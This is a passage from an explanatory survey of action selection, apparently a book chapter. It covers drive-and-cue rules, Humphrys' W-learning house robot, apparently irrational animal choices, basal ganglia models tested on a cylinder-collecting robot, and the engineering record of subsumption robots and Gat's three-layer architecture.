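How much persistence an agent needs depends on the world. If the water is eight steps away, the agent must stay eight steps per visit to break even. If it always stays for five, each deficit grows by 6 per cycle, as it did for the ditherer. If each step of consumption removes only 2, no visit is long enough, because both needs grow by 1 per step and the agent can serve only one at a time.

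### Multiplying the deficit by the cue

The two-resource problem has become a standard minimal test for action selection. For example, the artificial agents in *The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* balance a need for energy against a need for company. In 1997 Emmet Spier and David McFarland examined how close simple rules come to optimal behavior in such problems. Their rules combined each deficit with a cue, the strength of the outside signal that the resource is available.

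Multiplying each drive by its cue is enough to keep the agent alive in the four-step world. The cue is 1/(1 + distance), so it is 1 at the resource and 0.2 four steps away. An agent at the food therefore leaves only when a fifth of its thirst exceeds its hunger. Like the ditherer, it starts with hunger at 12 and thirst at 10. It eats for four steps, until its hunger is 0, and then walks to the water. As it walks, the water cue strengthens and the food cue weakens, so it doesn't turn back. After 35 steps it falls into a repeating cycle of four-step visits in which hunger never exceeds 12 and thirst never exceeds 13.

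That is nearly as good as possible. Hunger grows during the eight steps of walking and while the agent drinks. To hold both deficits steady, the two visits must total at least eight steps, so one of them lasts at least four, and the other need must reach at least 12. The rule gets within 1 of this limit without memory, forecasting or a persistence setting. The agent keeps eating because the food is closer than the water.

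The result depends on how fast the cue fades. If water four steps away still has a cue of 0.8, the same agent leaves the food too early, and both deficits climb past 30 before its visits become long enough to stop the rise. An animal that dies at a deficit of 25 would be dead by then. Multiplying deficit by cue also fails when a cue is missing. A thirsty animal with no water in range gives drinking a score of 0, however thirsty it is, and never searches for water.

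### Modules that learn how hard to compete

In these examples a designer chose the scale. Mark Humphrys, then at the University of Cambridge, asked whether the modules could work out their own bids. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, started from Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from rewards how good each action is in each state. After taking action a in state x, receiving reward r and arriving in state y, the program shifts its estimate Q(x, a) toward

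r + γ · (the highest Q available in y)

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Such estimates show how strongly a module prefers its action as well as which action it prefers. As Humphrys, in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, pointed out, they therefore show how much the module stands to lose if another module gets its way.

His W-learning turns that loss into a bid. Each module i proposes its best action aᵢ with a weight Wᵢ(x), and the robot performs the action with the highest weight. Every module that lost then shifts its weight toward

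Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ · the highest Qᵢ available in y)

which is the reward it expected if obeyed, minus what it got. Suppose a dirt-collecting module expected 0.9. Another module steered, the dirt module received nothing, and its best prospect from the new position is 0.5. With γ at 0.6, as in all these experiments, the loss is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the module's weight for that state moves toward 0.6. The winner's weight stays as it is. If the winner updated too, its loss would be zero, its weight would sink until it lost the lead, and the competition would never end.

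The test world was a simulated house on a grid. Dirt trailed after people, strangers and family members wandered through, and fires broke out at random and spread. The robot earned 1 point for picking up dirt, 5 for putting out a fire and 0.1 for arriving at its charging plug. It lost 1 point for getting in a family member's way, and smaller amounts at every step while a fire burned or a stranger was in the house unseen. Eight modules, each with its own reward, handled jobs such as finding dirt, following walls and identifying people. These are the scores per 100 steps:

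| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for everything | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program (fire, then people, then dirt) | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each module using only its own sensors | 13.446 |
| Central switch that learned which of five modules to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, each module using the full state | 14.871 |
| Highest Q wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

In the negotiated version, each module knows how valuable the other modules' actions are to it, so it can compute its losses immediately instead of learning them. A randomly chosen module starts as leader. If another module would lose more under the leader's action than the leader's current bid, it takes over with that loss as its bid. This repeats until no other module's loss exceeds the leader's bid. Settling a conflict took 2.3 rounds on average.

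Bidding by losses has a clear advantage over letting the highest Q win when a small diversion by one module helps another. In an example from Humphrys, one module values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. If the highest Q wins, the robot takes the first action, for a total value of 1.1. If the biggest loss wins, it takes the second, for a total of 1.9. Humphrys suspected that the house rarely produced such cases, because two goals that lie in nearly the same direction are good for both modules anyway. That would explain how letting the highest Q win beat two of the three forms of W-learning.

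Humphrys concluded that selfishness among modules is justified. But a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings and breeds new ones from the best, chose the size of each module's reward based on the overall score. The winning collection was therefore coherent partly because of this outside selection. The hand-written program had no comparable tuning, and the central switch worked with five modules whose rewards were all 1. The scores show that learned competition can work well in this house, but they are weak evidence that selfish modules beat central selection in general.

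He also described two collective rules, neither of which he tested in the 1996 paper. One picks the action with the highest total Q across all modules, and the other obeys the module whose preferred action causes the others the least total loss. He predicted that a robot run by the majority would play safe and sometimes dither, and that a module facing its last chance to reach its goal would be outvoted. At the other extreme, letting the module with the highest Q win makes the robot single-minded. He thought W-learning might be a useful compromise between the two. In his 1997 doctoral thesis, which has the same title as the paper, he argued that researchers had overlooked reinforcement learning as a way to solve action selection.

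The negotiated version, which performed best, need not act as if it maximized one quantity. Suppose three modules value three actions as follows.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Module 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Module 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If module 1 starts as leader, module 2 would lose 0.5 under action A, so it takes over. No module would lose more than 0.4 under B, so module 2 stays in control and the robot does B. If module 3 starts as leader, module 1 would lose 0.6 under C and takes over with a bid of 0.6. Module 2's loss of 0.5 under A is now too small to displace module 1, so the robot does A. The robot's action in the same situation therefore depends on which module started as leader, and no fixed ranking of A and B would predict it.

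W-learning can also fail to make an agent persist, because it calculates a module's loss as if the module were overruled once and then followed from the next step on. Each interruption in a long series therefore counts as a small loss, which is why the agent in the four-step world failed. With γ at 0.6, a reward four steps away counts for only 0.13 of its value. This weakness did not show up in the house because the robot had no need that grew. Its sensors did not include its battery level, and it could not run flat.

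### Circular choices that feed an animal best

The evidence that animals choose inconsistently is mixed. Economists call preferences transitive if anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. In *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, a volume edited by Bryson, Prescott and Seth (2005), Alasdair Houston, Mark Steer and two co-authors list experiments in which honeybees, gray jays and pigeons broke a version of this rule, and others that found no violation. They ask whether an established model of how animals choose between delayed rewards would predict the violations.

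The model's preferences can violate transitivity, because the value of a reward depends on the average wait between rewards, which the other option affects. Take three options: a tiny reward after 30 seconds, a slightly larger one after 10 seconds, and one about twenty times larger after 90 seconds. Against the first option, the second and third each draw 80 percent of the animal's responses, so transitive preferences would split responses evenly between them. The model instead gives 60 percent to the 10-second option. The average wait is 50 seconds when the first two options are available, 90 with the first and third, and 80 with the last two. The model matches real pigeons only qualitatively. In one experiment the animals' preferences departed from transitivity by 0.12, while under similar conditions the model's departed by 0.05.

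This model describes behavior without implying that it benefits the animal. In other work, inconsistent choices can be beneficial. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes a foraging model by McNamara and colleagues in which an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain can violate transitivity. The animal also violates the related principle that adding an irrelevant option should not change a choice, but only if options may disappear before it can return to them.

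Food that disappears can make an animal's choices circular. In a made-up example, an animal has nothing else to do and eats as much as it can from each pair of items it meets.

| Item | Food | Minutes to eat | Minutes it stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fruit | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Beetle | 3 | 5 | 1 |

When the animal is offered the moth and the fruit, it takes the moth first, because the fruit will still be there two minutes later and it can eat both, for 6 units in all. In the other two pairings it can have only one item. It takes the fruit over the beetle, and the beetle over the moth. An observer who records first choices sees the animal prefer moth to fruit, fruit to beetle, and beetle to moth, even though it has maximized total food each time.

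Repetition can reverse a choice as well. Wawerla's thesis on action selection for robots compares a small reward that comes quickly with a larger one that takes longer, with later rewards discounted at a constant rate. Suppose the small reward is 5 units every 4 steps, the large one is 10 units every 9 steps, and each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10 percent. The large reward is worth more if the choice is made once (3.9 against 3.3), but the small one is worth more if the choice repeats forever (9.5 against 6.3). An experimenter who assumes that the animal is making a single choice may therefore call it impulsive when it is planning for repeated choices.

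Differences in internal state can also make animals appear irrational. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that experimenters can describe options to people but have to train animals on them. Training with different sets of options can leave animals with different energy reserves, which may explain a change of preference. Houston and colleagues accept that this explains some reported anomalies, but not the intransitive choices they modeled. State can also change how consistent an animal's choices are. The marmosets in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* made fewer intransitive choices when hungry, although their preferences among foods did not appear to change. A consistency score therefore applies to an animal in a particular state, and a well-fed animal's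 score may be a poor guide to how it chooses when food matters.

### Judging coherence from the outside

An agent can pass any test of transitivity and still die, as the one that always serves the larger deficit does. The animal choosing among the moth, the fruit and the beetle fails the test but eats as much as possible. Momentary preferences are therefore a poor measure of coherence unless the observer also knows the agent's internal state, what it loses by switching, and what will be available afterwards.

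Adding such details can go too far, because an observer can always invent a quantity that a record of behavior maximizes, for instance by awarding one point for each action the agent took. The claim that an agent pursues one quantity is informative only if the observer names the quantity and the relevant state beforehand and then uses them to predict something new. Korn and Bach (2015) made such a claim in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*. They proposed that people make choices that minimize the probability of reaching a lower bound, such as starvation, and found that this explained choices in a virtual foraging task and in ordinary gambles better than classic economic models did. Their proposal also puts different needs on a common scale, since hunger and thirst can both be measured by the chance of a fatal shortage.

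Changing an agent's environment is a stronger test than observing it for longer. If the water moves from four steps away to eight, an agent that balances its needs should stay longer on each visit. An agent that always stays for five steps will not, and its deficits will start to grow. The agent that multiplies deficit by cue will adjust without any change to its rule. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on several species in which animals stayed longer at food sources, and switched less, as the sources moved farther apart. A failure after such a change needs careful interpretation, though, because a mechanism that suits one ecological niche may behave predictably badly outside it, as Seth and Bryson explain in *Natural action selection, modeling* (2009).

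A successful prediction does not show which mechanism produces the behavior. Houston's earlier model produced persistence through positive feedback, and a model by Ludlow produced it by having the current activity inhibit the others. Both reproduced what animals do after an interruption, and Marshall and colleagues note that it is hard to tell the models apart from behavior alone.

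## Robots modelled on the vertebrate brain's selector

Behavior alone may not show how an animal chooses between its needs, but neuroscientists can also trace the wiring in its brain. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that the basal ganglia are the vertebrate brain's specialized central selector. These connected structures deep in the brain receive signals from almost the entire cortex (the brain's outer layer) and from many regions beneath it. On this proposal, the basal ganglia select without planning and need information only about how urgent an action is at that moment, not about what it will achieve.

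### A gate that stays shut by default

Redgrave and colleagues consider a simplified animal that can feed, drink or flee, but can do only one at a time. The brain system for each behavior connects directly to the circuits that drive the muscles. A branch of that connection runs to the basal ganglia and signals how urgent the behavior is, which depends on the animal's needs and on what it senses. Hunger and the smell of food both raise the signal for feeding, and even a faint sign of a predator should raise the signal for fleeing above the others.

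The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the muscle circuits, so by default no behavior gets through. When feeding is the most urgent behavior, cells in the striatum, the main input structure, silence the output cells that block feeding. The feeding command then reaches the muscles along its own direct line. Another input structure, the subthalamic nucleus, excites the output cells for all the behaviors at once, which keeps drinking and fleeing blocked. In Brooks's robots, by contrast, a module's commands reach the motors unless another module overrides them.

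Drug experiments on rats support the idea of a gate by showing that the constant inhibition holds behavior back. When researchers removed it from cells that turn the head toward a touch, the rats could not resist turning toward anything that touched their whiskers and, when possible, biting it. They also failed to get used to repeated touches. The experiments are weaker evidence that the basal ganglia compare the behaviors, because a gate could also open in response to a choice made elsewhere.

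The urgency signals must also be on one scale to be compared, as McFarland and Sibly argued for an animal's motives in general. Redgrave and colleagues suggest, only as an interesting possibility, that this scale could be the overall intensity of firing in a group of cells, while the pattern of firing specifies the movement. This would fit a finding in the motor cortex of monkeys, where the strength of a group's combined signal influenced when the animal moved rather than where.

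### Counting the connections

Behaviors could also compete without a selector if each one inhibited all the others, as hunger and thirst do in the model by Marshall and colleagues. This takes n(n − 1) links for n behaviors, while a central selector takes 2n, one to and one from each behavior. For 50 behaviors, that is 2,450 links compared with 100. Adding one more behavior takes 100 new links without a selector and two with one. Nerve fibers take up space and use energy, so Redgrave and colleagues expect evolution to favor a central selector.

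The saving appears only as the number of behaviors grows, since with three, as in the office robot, both designs need six links. The count also omits the wiring inside the selector, which has to compare n signals. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that behaviors inhibit one another there, so many of the links may reappear, but over very short distances.

They also argue that a separate selector makes a system more modular, because each part can change on its own. If selection instead emerges from the interactions among behaviors, an engineer (or evolution) that improves one behavior may upset the switching among all of them.

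Their claim covers only competition between systems in widely separated parts of the brain. They accept that some kind of selection probably occurs throughout the brain, much of it without any central device.

### A robot that collects cylinders

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, tested whether a computer model of this circuit could control a robot. They based the task on the behavior of hungry rats, which at first keep close to the walls of an unfamiliar box and later carry food from a central dish to a corner. The two-wheeled robot was six centimeters across, had a gripper, and moved around a walled arena 55 centimeters square. Small cylinders stood in for food, and lamps marked two corners as nests. The robot's simulated fear declined with time in the arena, and its simulated hunger rose until it delivered a cylinder.

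The robot had five behaviors: look for a wall, follow a wall, look for a cylinder, pick one up, and deposit it. Each calculated its own urgency as a weighted sum. For looking for a cylinder, the sum was

0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × cylinder − 0.12 × gripper

where "cylinder" is +1 if one is nearby and −1 if not, and "gripper" is +1 if the gripper holds something and −1 if it is empty. Suppose the robot is in the open with fear at 1 and hunger at 0. Looking for a cylinder scores 0.18 and looking for a wall scores 0.41, so the robot heads for a wall. When it arrives, following the wall scores 0.44 and takes over. By the time fear has fallen to 0.5 and hunger has risen to 0.3, following the wall scores 0.335 and looking for a cylinder scores 0.345. A strongest-wins rule would switch at this point.

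The model instead feeds the scores through its simulated brain structures, which determine how strongly to block each behavior i:

blockingᵢ = 0.2 + 0.9 · S − Dᵢ − 0.3 · Gᵢ

S is the activity of the subthalamic nucleus summed over all five behaviors, so any urgent behavior raises the blocking of every other. Dᵢ is the striatum's signal to release behavior i. Gᵢ comes from a third structure, the globus pallidus, which regulates the balance between the other two. When no behavior is urgent, the blocking is 0.169 and the gate is shut. The gate opens in proportion as the blocking falls from 0.169 to 0, where it is fully open. The program multiplies each behavior's commands to the wheels and gripper by how far its gate is open, then adds the results. A half-open gate therefore gives slow movement, and two open gates give a mixture of two behaviors.

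Once the circuit releases a behavior, positive feedback through the thalamus, another deep brain structure, strengthens that behavior's input, so the robot persists with it.

The team called a selection clean if one gate was at least 95 percent open and the others were less than 5 percent open. Five 300-second trials produced about 10,000 selections, of which 84.4 percent were clean. In another 9.7 percent, gates opened only partly, and in 5.9 percent they all stayed shut. The robot never fully released one behavior while partly or fully releasing another. In 10.1 percent of time steps it continued with a behavior that was no longer the most urgent.

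Before using the robot, the team tested the circuit alone on 10,000 pairs of urgency values, and it made clean selections in 78.6 percent of them. It performed worst when both values were high and nearly equal, a situation the robot seldom encountered. When the team deliberately made several of the robot's behaviors very urgent at once, its conduct broke down in ways that resembled the behavior of animals in conflict.

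Some of the robot's coherence came from outside the selector. The designers chose the weights by hand and adjusted them while watching the robot, until it behaved appropriately. They also added "busy signals", which let a behavior raise its own urgency partway through a task, because a selector that receives only urgency has no other way to detect that a task is half finished. Suppose fear is 0, hunger is 0.5 and a cylinder is nearby. Picking it up scores 0.70 and looking for one scores 0.225. The robot has to back away to make room for its arm, and its short-range sensors lose the cylinder. Picking up then scores 0.28 and looking scores 0.465, which could make the robot abandon the cylinder and start searching again. To prevent this, the busy signal adds 0.78 to picking up until the arm is raised.

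These trials did not compare the circuit with a simpler rule. Prescott and colleagues cite one such comparison from 2003. In a robot survival task, Girard and colleagues found that a version of the model selected actions better than a standard winner-takes-all mechanism.

### Turning simulated dopamine up and down

Dopamine is a chemical that changes how strongly cells in the striatum respond to their inputs. The model represents the dopamine level by one number, λ, which all five behaviors share. The model multiplies the inputs to the cells that release a behavior by 1 + λ, and the inputs to the cells that increase the blocking by 1 − λ. The 2006 trials used λ = 0.20. For a behavior with an urgency of 0.4, before any feedback, the release signal D rises from 0.21 at λ = 0.03 to 0.28 at λ = 0.20 and 0.38 at λ = 0.46.

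In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, a 2024 preprint, largely the same team ran the robot at 18 settings of λ, with five two-minute trials at each, then 26 more at the settings with mixed results. A trial succeeded if the robot found and followed a wall, and later carried a cylinder to a nest corner.

| λ | Successful trials | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
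| 0.03 to 0.12 | none | slow movement or none, actions abandoned halfway |
| 0.15 and 0.18 | some | arm left down after grasping a cylinder |
| 0.20 to 0.28 | all 30 | none that affected the task |
| 0.31 and 0.34 | some | commands from losing behaviors mixed in |
| 0.37 | all 5 | some mixing |
| 0.40 and 0.43 | fewer than half | failed grasps, lost walls, rapid switching |
| 0.46 | none | the same, more severe |

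At low settings the robot was indecisive. The gates opened partway or not at all, and at 0.03 it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial even though its fear or hunger was strong enough that it should have moved. At slightly higher settings it moved but stopped some actions too early. Sometimes it grasped a cylinder and then quit the pick-up routine before raising its arm. The lowered arm blocked its sensors, so the robot treated the arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended.

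At high settings the robot began to do two things at once. While it followed a wall, commands from the cylinder search leaked into its steering and pushed it off course. When its sensors lost the wall, wall-following became less urgent and another behavior took over. Tests of the circuit alone had predicted that two gates would sometimes open fully at these settings, but this almost never happened in the robot, largely because it seldom met the very high urgency values included in those tests. At settings of 0.40 and 0.43, the robot needed an average of 21.3 bouts of behavior to complete a sequence that takes at least seven. When the team fully opened the winning behavior's gate and shut all the others in control trials, the average fell to 9.2, so most of the extra switching came from the leaks.

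The five behaviors and their weights had not changed. The robot's coherence depended on a single setting that none of its behaviors could correct, a drawback of central selection that the wiring count does not measure. The standard setting of 0.20 was at the lower edge of the reliable range. Some trials failed at 0.18, even though this reduction changes each of the two multipliers by less than 3 percent. The range might be wider with other weights, since the designers had tuned theirs by watching the robot, probably at the standard setting.

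The right setting also depended on the strength of the robot's needs. At 0.15, the robot met a cylinder earlier in failed trials, when its hunger was still low, than in successful ones (after 52 seconds on average, against 67). At 0.40 and 0.43 the pattern reversed, with averages of 63 seconds in failed trials and 37 in successful ones, because greater hunger made the commands of losing behaviors stronger.

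The preprint compares the low dopamine settings with Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine in the striatum declines and movements become slow and hard to start. Some patients walk more easily when stripes are painted on the floor, and some move almost normally when escaping from a fire. The robot also did better at low settings when urgency was high. Its slowness is weaker evidence, because the designers built the model to assume that dopamine makes it easier to release a behavior.

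### Jellyfish, flatworms and vertebrates

If a central selector is so vulnerable, why do animals have one? Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?*, argues that early animals managed largely without one, and that changes in body plan and brain size then made it necessary. He calls such a change a "forced move", Dennett's term for a solution that the constraints of a problem impose.

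Prescott begins with jellyfish, whose relatives were probably the first animals with nerves. The jellyfish *Aurelia* has one network of nerve cells for swimming and another for feeding. The networks have few connections between them, but the feeding network can slow or speed up the swimming rhythm, much as a higher layer in a subsumption architecture modifies a lower one. In another jellyfish, *Aglantha*, slow swimming and fast escape share some of their wiring, and he finds no part of the nervous system that specializes in choosing between them.

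Flatworms have a left and a right side, and a simple brain. When food touches the rear edge of the flatworm *Notoplana*, that edge grips it, the front of the body turns to take hold of it, and the front edge passes it to the mouth. After researchers removed the brain, the worm never turned. The rear edge passed the food directly to the mouth underneath the body, even when the gut was completely full. The local reflex worked without the brain, but the brain had been coordinating it with the rest of the body and stopping it when the worm had eaten enough. Koopowitz and Keenan, who studied these animals, proposed that brains evolved to stop the two sides of the body from doing contradictory things.

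Prescott adds that economical wiring matters more as vertebrate brains grow, because geometry prevents larger brains from maintaining the same density of connections between distant regions. He thinks this may have forced the evolution of the basal ganglia, and also of a second central selector in the brainstem. Vertebrates can still make some choices without the basal ganglia, their main selector. Infant rats can switch between behaviors before their basal ganglia have developed, and so can animals whose forebrains have been surgically removed.

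The comparison uses living animals, and jellyfish have been evolving for as long as vertebrates have. Prescott acknowledges that the flatworms in these experiments probably don't belong to the earliest branch of bilaterally symmetrical animals either. The experiments that removed the brain are good evidence that a flatworm needs central coordination. It is less clear that the flatworm's brain has a separate part for selection, as the basal ganglia proposal says the vertebrate brain does.

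### Competition within the cortex

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek holds that selection is spread across the circuits that guide movement, a view he also developed with Pastor-Bernier. His 2007 paper, one of those that Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007) introduce in *Modelling natural action selection*, concerns monkeys reaching for visible objects. Several possible reaches are active in the cortex at once and compete there through excitation and inhibition, while the same areas are still specifying the details of each movement. The basal ganglia and the front part of the cortex bias the competition but do not settle it. In Cisek's computer model, competition within the cortex was enough to produce a clear winner.

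In the Sheffield robot, by contrast, each behavior computes its motor command separately and the selector then determines which commands get through. The robot trials can't show which view is right, because the robot's simulated cortex had no competition of this kind. Both sides rely on models that show what a circuit could do.

The wiring argument is a weaker objection to Cisek's view than it first appears, because two possible reaches can compete within neighboring tissue, where links are short. The wiring needed for mutual inhibition is a stronger objection when the competing actions are controlled by distant parts of the brain, as with eating and fleeing, and Redgrave and colleagues made their claim about competition of that sort.

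Experiments on animals without a cortex also suggest that where selection happens depends on the type of choice. Rats and cats that have lost the whole cortex move less skillfully and learn some tasks badly, but they still eat, drink and groom in organized sequences when they need to. These basic choices therefore don't require competition in the cortex, although it may still decide between two reaches. Experience may matter as well. When Houk and colleagues recorded from monkeys turning toward a target, the output of the basal ganglia changed about as much for small corrective movements as for the main movement. They suggested that practice transfers part of the selection of a main movement to other areas such as the cortex, while the basal ganglia keep full control of corrections, which the animal can't learn in advance.

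## Engineers' reports of layered control failing, and what replaced it

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, engineers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, had already met a problem like the one Redgrave and colleagues expected in agents without a separate selector. *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991) describes how they used Brooks's design to build a controller for a simulated aircraft. It flew the aircraft from take-off to landing, but they found it hard to write and change.

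### Four complaints about a controller that flew

Gat quotes the complaints in his history of robot architectures. The aircraft examples below are made up to illustrate them.

The main complaint was that subsumption isn't modular enough, and Hartley and Pipitone regarded the other complaints as side effects of this one. A higher layer works by replacing signals inside a lower layer, so its programmer has to know how the lower layer works. Suppose the bottom layer of an autopilot holds a target altitude, and a landing layer brings the aircraft down by feeding it lower and lower targets. If a programmer rewrites the bottom layer to hold a rate of climb instead, the altitude wire disappears and the landing layer has nothing to write to. Brooks's rule against altering finished layers avoids this problem only if those layers never need to change.

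Hartley and Pipitone also found that they could not alter a low-level behavior, or the vehicle itself, "without redesigning the whole controller". Suppose an engineer adds fuel tanks that raise the aircraft's lowest safe speed from 60 knots to 66. The bottom layer needs only one new number, but the approach layer still holds 62 knots and the take-off layer still raises the nose at 63, because their programmers tuned them on the lighter aircraft. Both layers override the bottom one, so the aircraft isn't safe until somebody has found and corrected every such number.

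Brooks's remedy was to reduce the direct connections and let behaviors "communicate through the world", with one module changing something and another sensing the change. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. An aircraft rolling down the middle of a runway at 50 knots should accelerate if it is taking off and brake if it has just landed, though its speed, position and heading are the same. One stored bit recording the current maneuver would distinguish the two cases, but a module that has no memory and gets no messages can't use it.

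They also found the ranking of layers artificial in places, and sometimes wrong, because a low-level behavior should sometimes override a higher one. Suppose a high layer keeps the aircraft on a radio beam that slopes down to the runway, and a low layer keeps it from flying too slowly. If the aircraft sinks below the beam, the high layer raises the nose to climb back, which slows it down. Before it gets too slow, the low layer has to override the high one. In subsumption, however, later layers can override earlier ones, and engineers build the reflexes that keep a vehicle safe first. Brooks left Allen's Collide module free to halt the robot whatever the higher layers did, but such protection lasts only if no later layer interferes with it.

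These complaints come from one project, and someone else might have written a cleaner controller. But *Experiences with the subsumption architecture* (Arnold, 1989) had already raised several similar issues, including redundant code, how to divide up a problem, the complexity of large systems, and abstract reasoning. Arnold raised them after building a simulation tool for testing layers quickly, and illustrated them with only two sample layers, which is thin evidence about large systems. Still, the overlap between two separate projects makes it less likely that the problems Hartley and Pipitone reported were just their own mistakes.

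### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert, a physical robot designed to collect empty soda cans from offices, was a far more ambitious test. Jonathan Connell built its controller at MIT, and his 1989 report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, describes more than 40 independent behaviors running on 24 loosely connected processors. The robot located cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm, and brought them home using a compass and proximity sensors.

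Herbert relied heavily on communication through the world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks stressed that the modules producing its behavior sent one another no messages. The can finder drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search once the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm then pulled back. If a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would therefore carry on as if it had found the can itself.

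This made Herbert opportunistic, but it also invites Hartley and Pipitone's objection. The wheels stop in front of a can, but also when a person is in the way. If the arm had only the wheels' stopping as a signal, it would start searching for a can in front of the person.

Gat calls Herbert very unreliable. He reports that there is no record of it ever completing a can retrieval flawlessly, and that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Brooks's account is compatible with this. He credits Connell with demonstrating obstacle avoidance, wall following, can recognition and an arm that found and grasped cans, but he doesn't say how many trips the robot completed. A long task can usually fail even when each part works fairly well. If a retrieval takes ten steps and each succeeds nine times out of ten, all ten succeed only 35 percent of the time.

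"Flawlessly" is a demanding standard for this robot, though. An arm that misses a can may go on searching, because the conditions that started the search still hold. A run in which the robot missed two grasps and then brought a can home would fail Gat's test, but most people would count it as a success.

### Tooth and Rocky III

Tooth, completed in the summer of 1989, had an easier version of the same job. It measured 30 by 20 centimeters and ran on two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. A year later Rocky III showed a similar ability outdoors. According to Gat, both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing.

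The software of Tooth and Rocky III also had layers, but the higher layers gave input or advice to the lower ones instead of overriding their results. For example, a higher layer might pass down the direction of the beacon, and the avoidance layer would turn that way as far as the obstacles allowed. Allen's Pathplan did nearly the same thing when it sent headings to Avoid, but in Tooth and Rocky III this was the normal way for layers to connect. Each lower layer receives advice through a fixed interface, so a programmer can rewrite everything behind that interface without disturbing the layers above.

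It is hard to say how much of the robots' reliability came from this change. Gat concedes that Herbert was much more ambitious, since it had to find its cans with a laser vision system, while a light bulb is about the easiest target a robot can have. He also isn't neutral, because he helped develop the rival designs. Even 60 consecutive trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent.

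Tooth and Rocky III had one serious drawback, which Gat acknowledges. Nobody could give them a different task without rewriting their control program.

### What a robot should remember

Gat attributes the failures of both planning and reactive robots to how they handle internal state, the information a program stores from one moment to the next. A planning robot stores a model of the world, a plan, and its place in the plan, and it fails when these go out of date.

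Brooks's school avoided this by storing as little as possible and sensing the world again. But sensors miss things. When a sonar pulse hits a smooth wall at an angle, it bounces away from the robot, which then fails to detect the wall. If the robot responds only to its latest reading, it may drive into the wall. A robot that had stored the previous second's readings could infer that the wall was probably still there.

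Gat's solution is to divide the program into three parts according to what each one stores. He calls them the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator, and they run as separate processes.

| Part | What it may store | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost nothing, and only for a short time | A short, fixed limit on every cycle |
| Sequencer | Records of what has happened | Fast, normally with no search or prediction |
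| Deliberator | Predictions, such as plans | Slow, and the robot may change behaviors several times before it finishes |

The controller contains simple routines such as following a wall. The sequencer picks the routine to run and sets its parameters. In Gat's version, the sequencer also controls when the deliberator runs. In 3T, a related design, a planner instead produces plans for the sequencer to carry out.

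Gat also requires the controller's routines to detect their own failures, since nobody can write routines that never fail. Suppose each of Herbert's ten steps still failed one time in ten, but the robot detected every failure and retried the step once. If the retry was as likely to work as the first attempt, each step would succeed 99 percent of the time and the whole task about 90 percent.

### Alfred in the maze

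Gat describes one such robot, Alfred, in detail. It was a cylinder a foot across with a ring of twelve sonars. It competed in two events at a 1993 robot contest, and one person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

Alfred's controller slowed the robot immediately for any obstacle in an outer zone and stopped it for any obstacle in an inner zone. It let the robot speed up again only after several clear readings in a row. If a sonar misses a wall in 40 percent of its readings, a robot that relies on the latest reading alone would speed up 40 percent of the time. A robot that needs five clear readings in a row would do so about 1 percent of the time, if the misses are independent.

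A sonar at a bad angle to a smooth wall can miss it every time. When the robot Alfred followed a wall, its controller therefore rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance. The controller then turned Alfred back to the heading it had at its last valid reading, and stopped it if it traveled more than two meters without another one. This got Alfred past open doors, and an out-of-date record of a wall could mislead it for two meters at most.

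In one event, Alfred had to leave an office through one of three possible doors, at an unknown moment one to three minutes after the start. It wandered for a minute to work out its position from how far it could go in each direction, then headed for one door. If it hadn't got out by a time limit, it tried the next. Alfred came second in the event. Allen's wiring kept no record of which goals had failed, so Allen could drive back to the same wall. Alfred's sequencer stored which door it was trying, and that was enough to solve the problem without planning.

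The other event needed a search. Alfred had a complete and accurate map of a maze but did not know where in the maze it was. It found a wall, followed it, and recorded each turn until only one place on the map matched the sequence. The deliberator did the matching and then planned paths, in both cases by trying every possibility, which was practical because the maze was small. Alfred looked for a coffeepot and delivered it, and was the only robot to complete the event. (It had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so it had to be told when one was nearby.)

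Gat concluded that the sequencer makes it possible to control a real robot with very simple planning. The evidence comes from one robot in one contest, and an accurate map removes much of the difficulty. The design also solves the runway problem, because a sequencer can store whether the aircraft is taking off or landing.

According to Gat, at least three groups arrived at this structure more or less independently at about the same time. One was Connell, who built his sequencer on subsumption. Arkin, whose summed forces had also needed help from a planner, moved in the same direction. In *Planning to Behave*, Arkin and MacKenzie write that such designs came from recognizing that symbolic knowledge has a proper use in deciding how a robot behaves. The convergence is good evidence that robots needed all three kinds of computation, but weaker evidence for where to draw the boundaries between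 them. By Gat's own rules, Alfred's response to collisions belonged in the sequencer, but he admits that he put it in the controller because the robot had to back away quickly to relieve the strain on its motors.

### Behavior trees

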